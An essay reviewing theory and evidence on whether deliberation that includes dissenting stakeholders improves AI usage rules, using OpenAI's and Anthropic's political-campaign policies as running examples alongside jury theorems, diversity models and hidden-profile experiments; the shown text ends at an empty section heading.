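# Whether structured deliberation with dissenting stakeholders improves the rules set for AI

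## The question, the formats and what would count as improvement

Structured deliberation is discussion with a set task, supplied information, rules for speaking and a fixed way of reaching a result. Governments and researchers have used it since the 1970s to take advice on contested subjects such as gene technology, abortion and climate policy. Since about 2023 some AI companies have tried using it to set norms for AI, meaning what AI systems, and the people who build or use them, should and should not do. Supporters expect better rules, or at least more widely accepted ones, when the discussion includes dissenting stakeholders, meaning people or groups with something at stake who disagree with the sponsor, the majority or the draft rule. Sceptics expect that one interest will take over, that the parties will agree on something empty, or that no rule will result.

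### A disputed rule

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, forbids using the chatbot to write persuasive political messages at scale. Its *Usage policies* (2026) rule out political campaigning and lobbying, and its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* give the details. A candidate may get help with a speech that a person will deliver, but may not use ChatGPT to produce campaign emails, texts or messages for particular groups of voters, even if a staff member checks each one. Candidates also may not run a public chatbot that talks to voters. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains that the company is keeping the ban while the public, policymakers and campaigns work out norms for AI in politics.

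Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has moved the other way. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the company's old and new rules and found that on 12 November 2026, nine days after the US midterm elections, it dropped its ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". The remaining election rules in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mostly concern deception and disruption: automated messages to voters that conceal their artificial origin, fabricated endorsements, false claims about candidates or voting procedures, and interference with the vote itself. A campaign that wants honest appeals worded differently for each of a thousand voters therefore faces a blanket ban at the other company but not at Anthropic.

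People outside the companies disagree too. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes a Washington Post investigation that found 39 congressional candidates had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription. Eric Wilson, a Republican digital strategist, told the Post that OpenAI's rules can seem arbitrary, since a campaign may use ChatGPT to develop its policy on early-childhood education but not to write a social media post promoting it. He wants the company to take more advice from consultants and campaigns. Others worry that OpenAI is too lax. Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's decision that year to downgrade persuasion in its framework for severe risks looked like a mistake, given the growing persuasive power of language models. An AI safety researcher with no tie to OpenAI sided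 with the company.

Public preferences depend a good deal on the question asked. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, gave 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK descriptions of campaign outreach, varying whether a human or a chatbot would make contact and whether the aim was to inform or persuade. In both countries, respondents found outreach less acceptable when it aimed to persuade and when it came from AI. But in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible chatbot replies, and their rankings differed from the company's principles mainly over limits on speech, including political content. According to the website LLMBase, participants substantially supported more tailored political content, but OpenAI declined to adopt the change because of the risk of large-scale individualised targeting.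 Perhaps the first group imagined receiving the message and the second imagined asking for it. Neither group had to hear the other's case, which is the main thing deliberation would add to a survey.

### Where the rules are written

Rules about AI appear in company documents, standards, codes of practice and laws. Company documents include usage policies, which tell customers what they may do, and descriptions of how the model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. A company can change its own documents on its own authority. Anthropic published its new usage policy on 8 October 2026 and put it into force five weeks later.

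Standards are technical specifications that an industry coalition or a body such as the International Organization for Standardization agrees on. Companies adopt them voluntarily unless a law or contract makes them binding. C2PA, which OpenAI uses, is a standard relevant to political content because it attaches a record of origin to an image or video. For a code of practice, a public authority convenes companies and others to work out how to meet a legal duty, and companies choose whether to sign. The European Union's code for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that makers of the most capable models must assess. Laws bind everyone in a jurisdiction. More than 30 US states limit how politicians may use deepfakes, though the Post found that states often lack the means to enforce these laws and that some face constitutional challenges.

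Dissenters have more to lose when the rule is a law than when it is a company's policy. A consultant who dislikes OpenAI's policy can take the work to a rival, but must follow the law whichever company they use.

### The formats

Six formats recur in the evidence. Their sizes and lengths vary, so the figures given here are typical ones. Four of the formats (the citizens' assembly, consensus conference, citizens' jury and deliberative poll) are mini-publics, which are small groups of ordinary people who study an issue and give a judgement. Organisers usually choose the members by lot (sortition), often with adjustments so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education.

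A citizens' assembly has roughly 50 to 150 members, who meet on several weekends over some months. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* defines it by its selection of members by lottery, its broadly representative membership and the long time members spend on learning and facilitated discussion. The assembly produces collective recommendations, and members usually vote on each one.

A consensus conference is smaller, with about 10 to 25 lay people. They prepare over two weekends and question experts in public for three or four days. They then write a report that all of them can accept.

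In a citizens' jury, about 12 to 24 people spend three to five days on a fairly narrow question. They hear witnesses, then give a verdict and their reasons for it.

In a deliberative poll, a random sample of a few hundred people give their opinions twice, before and after a weekend of balanced briefing papers, moderated small groups and sessions with opposing experts. The output is the change in their individual answers, and the participants write nothing together.

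A Delphi panel consists of ten to several dozen experts, who don't have to meet. They answer questionnaires anonymously over two to four rounds, usually across weeks or months, and see a summary of the group's answers before they revise their own. The result is a set of estimates or statements, with a measure of how much the experts agree on each.

In a stakeholder negotiation, representatives of organised interests, commonly 10 to 30 of them, bargain for months or years over the text of the rule itself. Each representative answers to an organisation, which can refuse the deal afterwards.

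DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, notes that some places call them juries, panels or councils. It also cites a count by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, of 733 representative deliberative processes between 1986 and October 2023. That total covers several formats, so it does not show how many were full assemblies.

### Three roles for a dissenter

Suppose OpenAI convened a group to reconsider its ban on campaign messaging and wanted Wilson's objections heard. It could make him a member of the group that decides, a witness before that group, or a negotiating party with a veto.

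As a member he would hear all the evidence, argue with the others and vote, but he might lose every vote. This happened in an earlier programme in which OpenAI paid outside teams to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In each session, one team, Collective Dialogues, found a small group who felt strongly that an AI assistant should never be restricted from answering certain questions, and who strongly disliked the outcomes of majority voting. Collective Dialogues and two other teams designed their processes to look for proposals with strong support across polarised groups. This amounts to a stricter decision rule (the level of agreement a proposal needs to pass).

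As a witness, Wilson would present his case, answer questions and leave. He would have no vote, so his influence would depend on whether he convinced the members. Who picks the witnesses therefore matters a lot, because a panel is unlikely to consider an objection that nobody has raised.

As a negotiating party, Wilson could withhold consent. How much leverage that gives him depends on the fallback, meaning what happens if the parties reach no agreement. If OpenAI's ban stays in force when talks fail, its defenders can wait and Wilson has to offer them something, whereas if the ban lapses, he can wait.

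The decision rule can make members resemble negotiators. Under unanimity every member has a veto, including a retired teacher who was chosen by lot and represents nobody. Unlike a negotiator, though, the teacher can change her mind without asking an employer or a trade association.

### Quality and legitimacy

Quality is one of two respects in which a rule can improve, and evidence about either is often weak evidence about the other. A rule's quality depends on how well it fits the evidence, how workable it is, and how well its drafters foresaw the harms, including those the rule itself might cause.

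A rule fits the evidence if the harm it targets occurs roughly as its drafters suppose. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested whether a chatbot could covertly change people's views on universal basic income in ordinary use, where the subject might come up only briefly in a conversation about something else. Eight weeks of this had little effect, although the researchers had picked an issue on which attitudes should be easy to move. One possible explanation they give is that a passing mention is much weaker than the sustained, information-dense conversations that make chatbots persuasive in survey experiments. That weakens the case for treating quiet steering as the main danger, and gives some support to OpenAI's ban on campaign chatbots that argue with voters at length. The support is limited because a campaign,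 unlike an experimenter, cannot make voters sit through the conversation.

Workability means that people can tell what the rule requires and that someone can enforce it. OpenAI's ban does poorly on workability. In the Post's tests, ChatGPT wrote fundraising texts aimed at mothers but refused the same request some weeks later. It also wrote a donation email for a named candidate and declined to do so later the same day. As for foreseen harms, drafters of such a ban would need to ask whether it handicaps the campaigns that obey it. Katie Harbath, a technology policy consultant, told the Post that some on the left ask why they should hold back if the right does not.

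Legitimacy also has three parts: who took part, how fairly the process ran, and whether outsiders accept the result, which is called perceived legitimacy. Acceptance by those who lost is the strongest evidence of perceived legitimacy. For example, consultants who keep to a ban they argued against provide much better evidence than consultants who applaud the end of a ban on their trade.

A rule can gain on one scale and lose on the other because the two depend on different things. A total ban on AI campaign outreach might well be popular, judging by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's respondents, but it could be impossible to enforce. A panel of specialists might draw a more accurate line between persuasion and deception but find that nobody outside the panel accepts it, because nobody outside had a say. Adding participants broadens inclusion but also brings more objections that have to be met with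 concessions. OpenAI faced a conflict within legitimacy itself in its 2025 exercise. Automated steps let it process answers from more people, but the company conceded that humans may find such steps harder to interpret, so the process might not offer enough legitimacy.

### Signs of capture, dilution and stalemate

Capture means that one interest gains control of the agenda, information, membership or text, so that the result serves it. An observer can check who paid for the process, who chose the members and witnesses, and how speaking time and seats were divided. Drafts are better evidence. If passages of the final rule match one party's submission, and that party's amendments succeeded far more often than anyone else's, there is reason to suspect capture, though the party may simply have had the best arguments. The suspicion is stronger if the record contains no reasons for rejecting other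 parties' amendments, or if the people the rule burdens had no seat.

Dilution means reaching agreement by removing or softening the provisions that mattered. Readers can spot it by comparing successive drafts, where "must" becomes "should where appropriate", a number or deadline disappears, exemptions multiply, or the penalty goes. A simple test is whether any party that signed would have to change what it does. Softer wording alone does not prove dilution, because drafters sometimes drop a provision because it did not work. There is no sign that Anthropic deleted its targeting ban to win anyone's agreement, although the deletion looks like dilution on paper. The policy also became stricter in places. According to Rijo's comparison, the company can now act when it suspects a violation, where before it had to learn of one, and it added a section against deceptive campaigns.

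Stalemate is the easiest of the three to see. The process ends or drags on without a rule because some party can block it or leave. The convenor extends missed deadlines, the same clauses stay in dispute from draft to draft, a party walks out, and the fallback remains in force. Slowness alone is weak evidence of stalemate. Stronger signs are that the list of open points isn't getting shorter and that the party asking for more time is the one that benefits from the fallback.

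### Better than a rule written by whom?

Claiming that deliberation improved a rule means comparing it with the rule that would otherwise exist, and the choice of comparison can decide the answer in advance. Few AI rules are written by one executive in an afternoon, and comparing against such a rule would make almost any alternative look good. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company may propose changes to the document, dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from many departments approve the final version. The company adds that real consensus is often possible once people write the trade-offs down precisely, so its staff already deliberate with one another. In its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), Anthropic attributes its yearly revisions to the changing capabilities of its models and to feedback from customers. Those customers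 include campaigns that buy access to Claude, but voters don't count as customers just because they receive the campaigns' messages.

The useful question is therefore what outsiders who disagree add to a process of this kind. Reasonable baselines also include a staff draft opened to public comment, an expert committee, a bill in a legislature, and no rule at all. A citizens' assembly might do better than a legislature on a subject that splits the parties, but worse than competent staff on a technical one.

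The cleanest test would give the same brief and deadline to a deliberating group and to the usual drafters, then have judges rate both texts without knowing who wrote them. Sponsors rarely pay to have the same rule drafted twice, so researchers mostly rely on partial substitutes. Control groups in deliberative polls show whether discussion changed people's opinions, but not whether it produced a better rule. Survey experiments can measure a rule's acceptance but not its quality. Comparing drafts from before and after deliberation shows what changed, though the staff might have made the same changes anyway.

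Two further difficulties affect nearly all the real cases. Sponsors choose which questions to hand over, and they may choose those on which they are already stuck or those where an unwelcome answer would matter little to them. They also usually make the final decision. In its 2025 exercise, OpenAI adopted some of the changes it drew from participants' answers, deferred others and set the rest aside, so the resulting rules reflect its reviewers' judgement as well as the public's. Evaluators therefore have to measure uptake, the extent to which those with power adopt what a group recommends, separately from the merit of the recommendations.

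## What theory predicts when opponents deliberate

The people who write an AI company's rules already argue with one another, so anyone who wants to bring in their opponents has to explain what the opponents would add. Some theorists say that opponents know things the drafters don't, and others say that they look for solutions differently. Theorists have proved theorems based on both ideas, but advocates often overstate what the theorems prove. Critics of deliberation have their own theories about how groups talk themselves into extreme positions, weaker members fall silent, and lobbies outlast everyone else.

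### Majorities and shared mistakes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group choosing by majority between two options, one of them correct. He assumed that each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and that members' errors are independent, so one person's mistake gives no clue about anyone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that, under these assumptions, larger groups are more reliable, and the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as the group grows.

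Take 11 voters who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least six of them are, so the calculation adds up the chances of exactly six, seven and so on up to eleven correct votes:

P = Σ (k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k) ≈ 0.753

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if 11 people vote independently between two options and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 such voters, it is right about 98% of the time. But when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority does worse than its members. If each of the 11 is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time.

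The weak point is the assumption that votes are independent. A secret ballot does not make them so, because voters who have never met may still have relied on the same evidence or learned the same way of thinking. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this is normal in courtrooms and in many expert panels.

Suppose the 11 voters have all read the same safety report. The report is sound two times in three, and each reader then has an 80% chance of being right. It is misleading one time in three, and the chance then falls to 20%. Each reader is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is now right only about 66% of the time. Adding thousands of readers could not raise that above 67%, because when the report is misleading, the majority of a larger group is even more likely to be wrong.

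Dissenters can improve a group's decisions even if they are slightly worse judges, as long as their errors are independent. If three colleagues are each right 60% of the time and always make the same mistakes, their majority is also right 60% of the time. If two outsiders who are each right only 58% of the time but err independently replace two of them, the majority is right about 63% of the time. The benefit shrinks if everyone then relies only on the same briefing book from the organisers.

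### What happens when the dissenters speak

Bauer and Haret (2026), in *You All Need to Hear This*, modelled a group whose members talk to each other, unlike Condorcet's voters. The group chooses between two options, and the better one has more facts in its favour. Each member starts with a few random facts and sides with the option that most of those facts support. After a first vote, members who disagree with the result disclose every fact they hold for their own side. Everyone takes in the new facts, and the group votes again. Discussion ends when nobody disagrees or when the dissenters have no new facts to disclose.

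In this model, members disclose facts only when somebody thinks the majority is wrong, and this can lead the group to choose the worse option. Bauer and Haret give an example with nine facts, five for option A and four for option B, and three members who know three facts each. Two members favour A, each knowing two facts for it and one against. The third favours B and discloses two facts for it that are new to the others. Each of the others now knows three facts for B and two for A, so the group unanimously favours B. Because nobody dissents any more, nobody discloses the facts for A.

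In large groups, the result depends on how many facts each member knew beforehand. Suppose there are 100 facts, 60 of which favor A. A large group almost certainly starts with a majority for A. If each member began with 40 facts or fewer, the dissenters' disclosures persuade everyone to support B, and discussion ends. If each began with somewhat more than 40 but fewer than 65, the majority switches to B, but a few members still support A. As the new dissenters, they disclose all the facts for A, and the group switches back. If each began with about 70 or more, the majority supports A throughout.

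Bauer and Haret concede that the range in which deliberation does badly is perhaps the more realistic one. They recommend letting people reply to replies, which would fix the problem for groups in the middle range but not for a group that has already become unanimous. In that case, a chair would have to make the majority present its evidence too, since anyone in the model who sees all 100 facts chooses A. In their simulations, groups also do well when the better option is somewhat less prominent than its rival, because its supporters then start as a minority and have a reason to speak. The model leaves out lying and bargaining, and its members cannot reject a fact, so it probably describes a citizens' jury better than a negotiation among lobbyists.

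### Diversity and ability

The other argument for including outsiders is that they help a group find solutions. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, found that a team picked at random from a pool of capable problem solvers outperformed a team of the best individuals. They supported this with a theorem and a computer simulation.

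*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example with four possible states, which can be read as four drafts of a rule, A to D, from worst to best. One drafter can turn A into B and C into D, but sees no way to improve B. Another can only turn B into C. Working alone, the first drafter does better on average than the second but gets stuck at B, as would ten copies of the first drafter. Working together, the two drafters always reach D.

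In the simulation, the possible solutions are 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random score. A solver is a set of three step lengths, such as 4, 12 and 5, and moves whenever one of its steps lands on a higher score. When one solver gets stuck, the next takes over from the same point. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) reports results for teams of nine on 1,000 random circles. Teams of randomly chosen solvers averaged 94.82, teams of top scorers averaged 92.53, and the random team scored higher 97.6% of the time.

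The political theorist Hélène Landemore built an argument for democracy on this result. She argues that nobody can predict which problems a country will face, and therefore whose way of thinking it will need, so the safest policy is to include everyone on equal terms. Where that is impractical, she favours choosing representatives by lot. Romaniega quotes her as saying that under the right conditions a random group of people who think differently will do better than "a bunch of Einsteins". If that were generally true, it would be a strong reason to let a citizens' assembly, rather than a panel of specialists, draft rules for AI.

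Abigail Thompson's *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) attacks both the theorem and the simulation. Thompson finds the theorem false as stated, because it needs an extra condition that no two solutions have the same value. With that condition added, she considers it trivial, because it assumes that no solver always succeeds alone and that all of them together always do, and then concludes that all of them together beat the best one.

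The comparison between teams of equal size depends on cloning. Thompson imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die. A team of fifty picked by throwing the die will almost certainly include all six. Ten thousand throws will produce far more than fifty copies of the best solver, so the "best fifty" will all be copies of that solver and achieve no more than one would alone. Human job applicants aren't copies of one another. Thompson points out that ten copies of an algorithm told to paint a house would all paint the same wall, while ten people probably wouldn't.

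She also reran the simulation with teams chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure. These teams did worse than the typical random team, so she attributed the original result to randomness.

Her critics mainly disputed her last point and what follows from the others. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, called her objections to the theorem incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to its validity, though he valued her discussion of randomness. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, argued that diversity, properly measured, does explain the result. Grim and colleagues added that the missing condition is easy to supply and that some diverse teams regularly beat random ones.

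The replies show that diversity contributes to the result in the simulation, but they support Landemore's argument much less, because of what "ability" means there. The scores around the circle are random, so a solver who does well on one circle has no advantage on the next. Grim and colleagues describe the top scorers as lucky rather than expert. When they smoothed the scores so that skill carried over between similar problems, teams of experts usually won. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, accept the proof but call it a weak claim that certain groups exist, and say nobody can responsibly use it to choose a real team. They found that in nearly half the runs the random team's members had all twelve possible steps between them, so the team could try everything. When they built in a pattern that skilled solvers could exploit, ability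 won in small teams on simple tasks, and diversity had a slight advantage in larger teams on complex ones.

A more basic difficulty for disputes over AI rules is that, as Romaniega points out, every solver in the theorem ranks the possible solutions identically, which is why the group always ends in unanimity. Eric Wilson, the Republican strategist who finds OpenAI's campaign rules arbitrary, may well rank the drafts differently from the people who wrote them. If he thinks D is the worst draft, he won't help anyone reach it. The theorem therefore supports including people who think differently about how to reach the drafters' goal, but not including people because they have a different goal.

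### Whether value questions have right answers

Condorcet's theorem is similarly limited because it assumes that one option is objectively correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this the theorem's main metaphysical assumption. It holds for a vote on whether AI-written messages change how people vote, but may not hold for a vote on how to weigh a campaign's freedom of speech against a voter's wish to be left alone.

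In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) note that people who want the public to decide AI's values usually start from the fact that reasonable people disagree about values, and that nobody knows who is right or even whether anyone is. If these people then argue that a large electorate will find the right answer, they assume that a right answer exists, which they have just doubted. And if one does exist, supporters of rule by experts can apply the jury theorem too, with only experts voting.

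Theorists can apply the jury theorem to part of a rule despite this tension, because most AI rules combine claims that evidence could settle with judgements about what matters more. Dissenters can improve the factual claims for the reasons given by Condorcet and by Bauer and Haret. On the value judgements, they can point out a contradiction or an interest that the drafters forgot. Any further case for including them has to rest on fairness.

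Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising version of the fairness argument is about coercion. If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its makers disapprove, and people have no practical way to shop without it, the makers are forcing their values on those people, and giving them a say in the rule might make that legitimate. But if shoppers can easily use another assistant or go to the shop themselves, nobody is coercing them. By that reasoning, a company that dominates its market has more need to include dissenters than one with many rivals.

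Even where coercion is a danger, a democratic process may not remove it. Somebody has to choose the process, and a person who rejects its rules can reject its result. Participants who disagree deeply may also agree only on what Steingrüber and Baum call the "lowest common normative denominator", which would contain too little to govern an AI system. Anyone who fills in the missing detail is again imposing values. Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgement with targeted public input, along with safeguards against AI monopolies.

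### Extremes, silence and stamina

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002) that a group whose members lean the same way tends to move further in that direction after talking. One cause is the supply of arguments. Suppose six people who favour a ban each know two arguments for it and one against, with no overlaps. After a full exchange, each knows twelve arguments for and six against. For anyone who judges by the difference, the margin in favour has grown from one to six, although nobody hid anything. The other cause is reputation. People who like to be seen as slightly more committed than average keep adjusting their positions as they discover where the average is. Sunstein's theory is the best reason to fear a rule-writing group made up only of safety researchers or only of campaign consultants, and it favours including opponents.

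The political theorists Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young doubted that including opponents is enough. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), Sanders argued that the call for calm, reasoned talk about the common good favours people whom others already regard as reasonable, so some members go unheard however good their arguments are. She proposed a larger role for testimony, which lets people describe their situation without first finding common ground. Young, in *Communication and the Other* (1996), also defended storytelling and rhetoric against a narrow preference for formal argument. In a deliberation about AI rules, a voter deceived by a chatbot may have only a story to tell, while a vendor's lawyer brings a formal presentation. If the voter stays quiet as a result, the group may treat that silence as agreement when it records a consensus.

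Sunstein's remedy can therefore make this problem worse, because the weaker side is most likely to fall silent in a mixed group. Sunstein saw some value in letting marginalised groups talk among themselves first. A convenor could do that and then bring the groups together.

Chantal Mouffe's objection in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism?* (1999) is harder to accommodate. She held that every consensus rests on power and excludes somebody, and that a healthy democracy keeps its conflicts visible, with opponents who treat each other as legitimate adversaries. On her view, a unanimous report on AI in politics should make readers ask who was left out. This suspicion is useful, but it offers little help to someone who has to publish a single rule by a deadline. Publishing the minority's objections alongside the rule would partly answer her.

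Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why some interests might not turn up at all. Suppose a rule on AI campaign messages would cost five vendors $2 million each and would be worth $3 to each of 10 million voters. The total benefit to voters would be $30 million, and the total cost to vendors $10 million. A vendor would still pay a lawyer to attend every meeting for a year, while hardly any voter would give up an evening for $3, particularly as voters get the benefit whether or not they attend. The longer and more technical the process, the greater the vendors' advantage. Choosing members by lot and paying them brings some of those voters into the process, but the vendors can still concentrate on influencing the witnesses, the briefing papers and the officials who will act on the recommendations.

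### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

Deliberation can be useful without producing agreement on the answer. John Dryzek and Christian List made this case in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* (2003), and Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer extended it in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006). The second paper uses the term "meta-consensus" for agreement about how a dispute is structured. Opponents may accept that each other's values are legitimate, that each other's factual beliefs are credible, or that they are choosing among the same options along the same scale.

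Agreement on the scale matters because, without it, majority preferences can form a cycle, as Condorcet also discovered. If three people rank a ban on AI campaign messages, a compulsory label and no rule, two of them could prefer the ban to the label, two the label to no rule, and two no rule to the ban.

- A privacy campaigner prefers the ban, then the label, then no rule.
- An election official prefers the label, then no rule, then the ban.
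- A consultant prefers no rule, then the ban, then the label, because honest campaigns would label their messages and dishonest ones wouldn't.

The ban beats the label by two votes to one, the label beats no rule, and no rule beats the ban. Whichever option the group adopts, a majority prefers another, so the result depends on who decides the order of the votes.

Now suppose discussion persuades all three that the question is how strict to be, with the label between no rule and the ban. The consultant still wants no rule, but now prefers the label to the ban because the label is less strict. The label then beats both other options, although all three people have kept their first choices. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that this holds generally. If the options lie on one shared scale, and each voter likes them less and less moving away from their favourite in either direction, the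 middle voter's favourite cannot lose a majority vote against any other option.

But the group escaped the cycle by no longer counting the consultant's complaint about dishonest campaigns, which may have been correct. Whoever proposes the scale also influences the answer, as Mouffe would point out. For example, people debating how strict OpenAI's rule should be assume that OpenAI should be making the rule.

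### Five parties, two fallbacks

A shared scale makes it possible to work out what different decision rules would allow. Suppose five parties are negotiating how strict an AI rule should be. They want strictness levels of 1, 4, 6, 7 and 9, and each prefers the option closest to its own level.

Suppose first that no rule exists, so the fallback is 0. Under unanimity, the party that wants 1 has to agree. It will reject anything stricter than 2, because 2 is as far from what it wants as 0 is. A majority can instead pass 6, which the middle party wants, and no amendment can then defeat it. Unanimity dilutes the rule, because four of the five parties wanted at least 4 and the most they can get is 2.

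Now suppose a rule of strictness 3 is already in force and stays in force if the talks fail. The party that wants 1 will veto anything stricter, and the party that wants 4 will veto anything looser. Requiring unanimity therefore produces stalemate, but a majority can still raise the strictness to 6, by three votes to two.

| Votes needed | Fallback of 0 | Fallback of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All five | Nothing stricter than 2 | No change |
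| Four of five | Nothing stricter than 8 | Nothing stricter than 5 |
| Three of five, with free amendments | 6 | 6 |

The stalemate leaves a stricter rule in force than the successful negotiation can produce. An observer who counts agreements as successes would therefore wrongly rank the negotiation above the stalemate.

The same example can produce capture. If the fallback is 0, a majority decides and only the party that wants 9 may make a proposal, it can propose exactly 9 and win, because the parties that want 6 and 7 prefer 9 to 0. Control of the agenda moves the result from 6 to 9 even though no one's preferences have changed.

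Persuasion can also change the outcome. If discussion moves the most reluctant party's wish from 1 to 3, the strictest rule it will accept over a fallback of 0 rises from 2 to 6. With a fallback of 3, the same shift changes nothing, because the fallback is now exactly what that party wants. Real negotiators can also trade across issues, such as by accepting a stricter rule in return for a later starting date, so unanimity probably works somewhat better than the model predicts.

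Requiring unanimity may also make people less frank, even though a member with a veto can admit a weakness without being outvoted. In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (2006), David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen showed that unanimity supports full sharing of information only if everyone knows that all the members want the same thing, whereas majority rule can sometimes support it when members are unsure of one another's preferences.

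Suppose any member can veto a new rule, and a member who favours it has seen one test suggesting that it won't work. If she mentions the test, someone may veto the rule. If she hides it and others then produce more bad news, she can still veto the rule herself, so she risks little by hiding it. Under majority rule she has no veto, and misleading the others could leave her with a bad rule she can't stop. The argument depends on the others being unable to check what she knows, so it would be considerably weaker if every party had to hand over its test results.

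### Predictions

These theories disagree about enough to be worth testing, and they imply several things that researchers could observe.

1. On questions with checkable answers, groups whose members hold different information should beat groups whose members hold the same information, provided that the majority discloses its evidence as well as the dissenters. If only dissenters do so, some groups with correct majorities should become unanimously wrong.
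2. Like-minded groups should move further in the direction they already lean. Mixed groups should do so less, but their lower-status members should speak less and win fewer changes than they do among themselves.
3. Discussion should bring people's rankings onto a common scale more often than it changes their first choices, and voting cycles should become rarer.
4. Where every party has a veto, the final text should lie close to the wish of the party most content with the fallback. Changing the fallback should move the text more than adding meetings does.
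5. As an open, unpaid process drags on, organised interests should make up a growing share of those attending and of those whose amendments succeed. Paying members chosen by lot should slow the change in attendance more than the change in amendments.

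## Laboratory experiments on dissent in groups

Psychologists and political scientists have tested several of these predictions on small groups of volunteers. In a laboratory, the experimenter can decide who knows what, who disagrees and how much agreement the group needs. Some tasks also have a right answer, which rules for AI rarely have, so the experimenter can count how often disagreement leads a group to it.

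### Facts that only one member knows

Suppose three people have to choose between two drafts of a rule, A and B. Draft B has three merits, and all three people know them. Draft A has four. Everyone knows one of these, and each person also knows one that the others don't. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong uses the same distribution for two candidates. Applied to the drafts, it looks like this:

| Merit | First member | Second member | Third member |
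|---|---|---|---|
| All three merits of B | Known | Known | Known |
| A's first merit | Known | Known | Known |
| A's second merit | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
| A's third merit | Unknown | Known | Unknown |
| A's fourth merit | Unknown | Unknown | Known |

Suppose a group must choose between options A and B. Each member knows of two merits in A and three in B, so everybody prefers B. If they pooled what they know, they would count four merits for A and three for B. Psychologists call this distribution of information a hidden profile.

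Ordinary conversation tends to hide the fact that draft A has more merits than draft B. Suppose all three members of a group know B's three merits, while A has one merit that they all know and three that only one person each knows. If each person mentions each merit they know with a probability of one half, a merit known to all three comes up with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, while a merit known to one person comes up half the time. On average the group will hear about 2.6 merits of B (3 × 0.875) and 2.4 merits of A (0.875 + 3 × 0.5), even though nobody is pushing for either draft. The imbalance grows if people prefer to mention facts that support their own first choice, as Stasser and Titus expected in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985).

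Stasser and Titus had students read about three candidates for student body president and then choose one in groups of four. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four good points each. When every student read the full profiles, 83% of groups chose A. In the other groups, each student saw only two of A's good points but all four bad ones. The members of each group still had all the facts between them, but only 18% of these groups chose A. After the discussion, students remembered more points in the winner's favour than before, but no more points against the winner.

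The two researchers had expected disagreement to help groups find A, but it didn't. When the handouts pointed all four students towards B, 24% of groups found A. When the handouts pointed two students towards B and two towards C, 12% did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Every group that found A from partial handouts included at least two students who had favoured A from the start.

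In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues thought this a poor test of disagreement, because the handouts had only loosely determined whom the students preferred. They asked German students to hire an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and the other three had four strengths and six weaknesses each. But each student saw only three of the best candidate's strengths and all three weaknesses, and all four strengths but only two weaknesses for each rival. After the students wrote down their preferences, the researchers formed groups of three according to whether the members agreed. Every group had to reach a unanimous decision.

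| Before the discussion | Groups | Share that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

Groups whose members disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and brought up 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups whose members agreed. One group whose members agreed named their candidate and stopped without mentioning any facts. Having one dissenter helped about as much as having a three-way split.

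A dissenter can therefore improve a group's decision even when mistaken, but the benefit is modest. Of the 46 groups with mistaken dissenters, 12 hired the best pilot, compared with 2 of the 28 groups without dissent. The 62% figure may also overstate the benefit of dissent a little, because the researchers could not assign anyone to prefer the best candidate, and the students who did so unprompted may have been better judges. Groups whose members all had the full facts chose the best candidate every time. A convenor who can circulate the whole file should do that first, and rely on dissenters for whatever the file leaves out.

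### Sincere dissent and the devil's advocate

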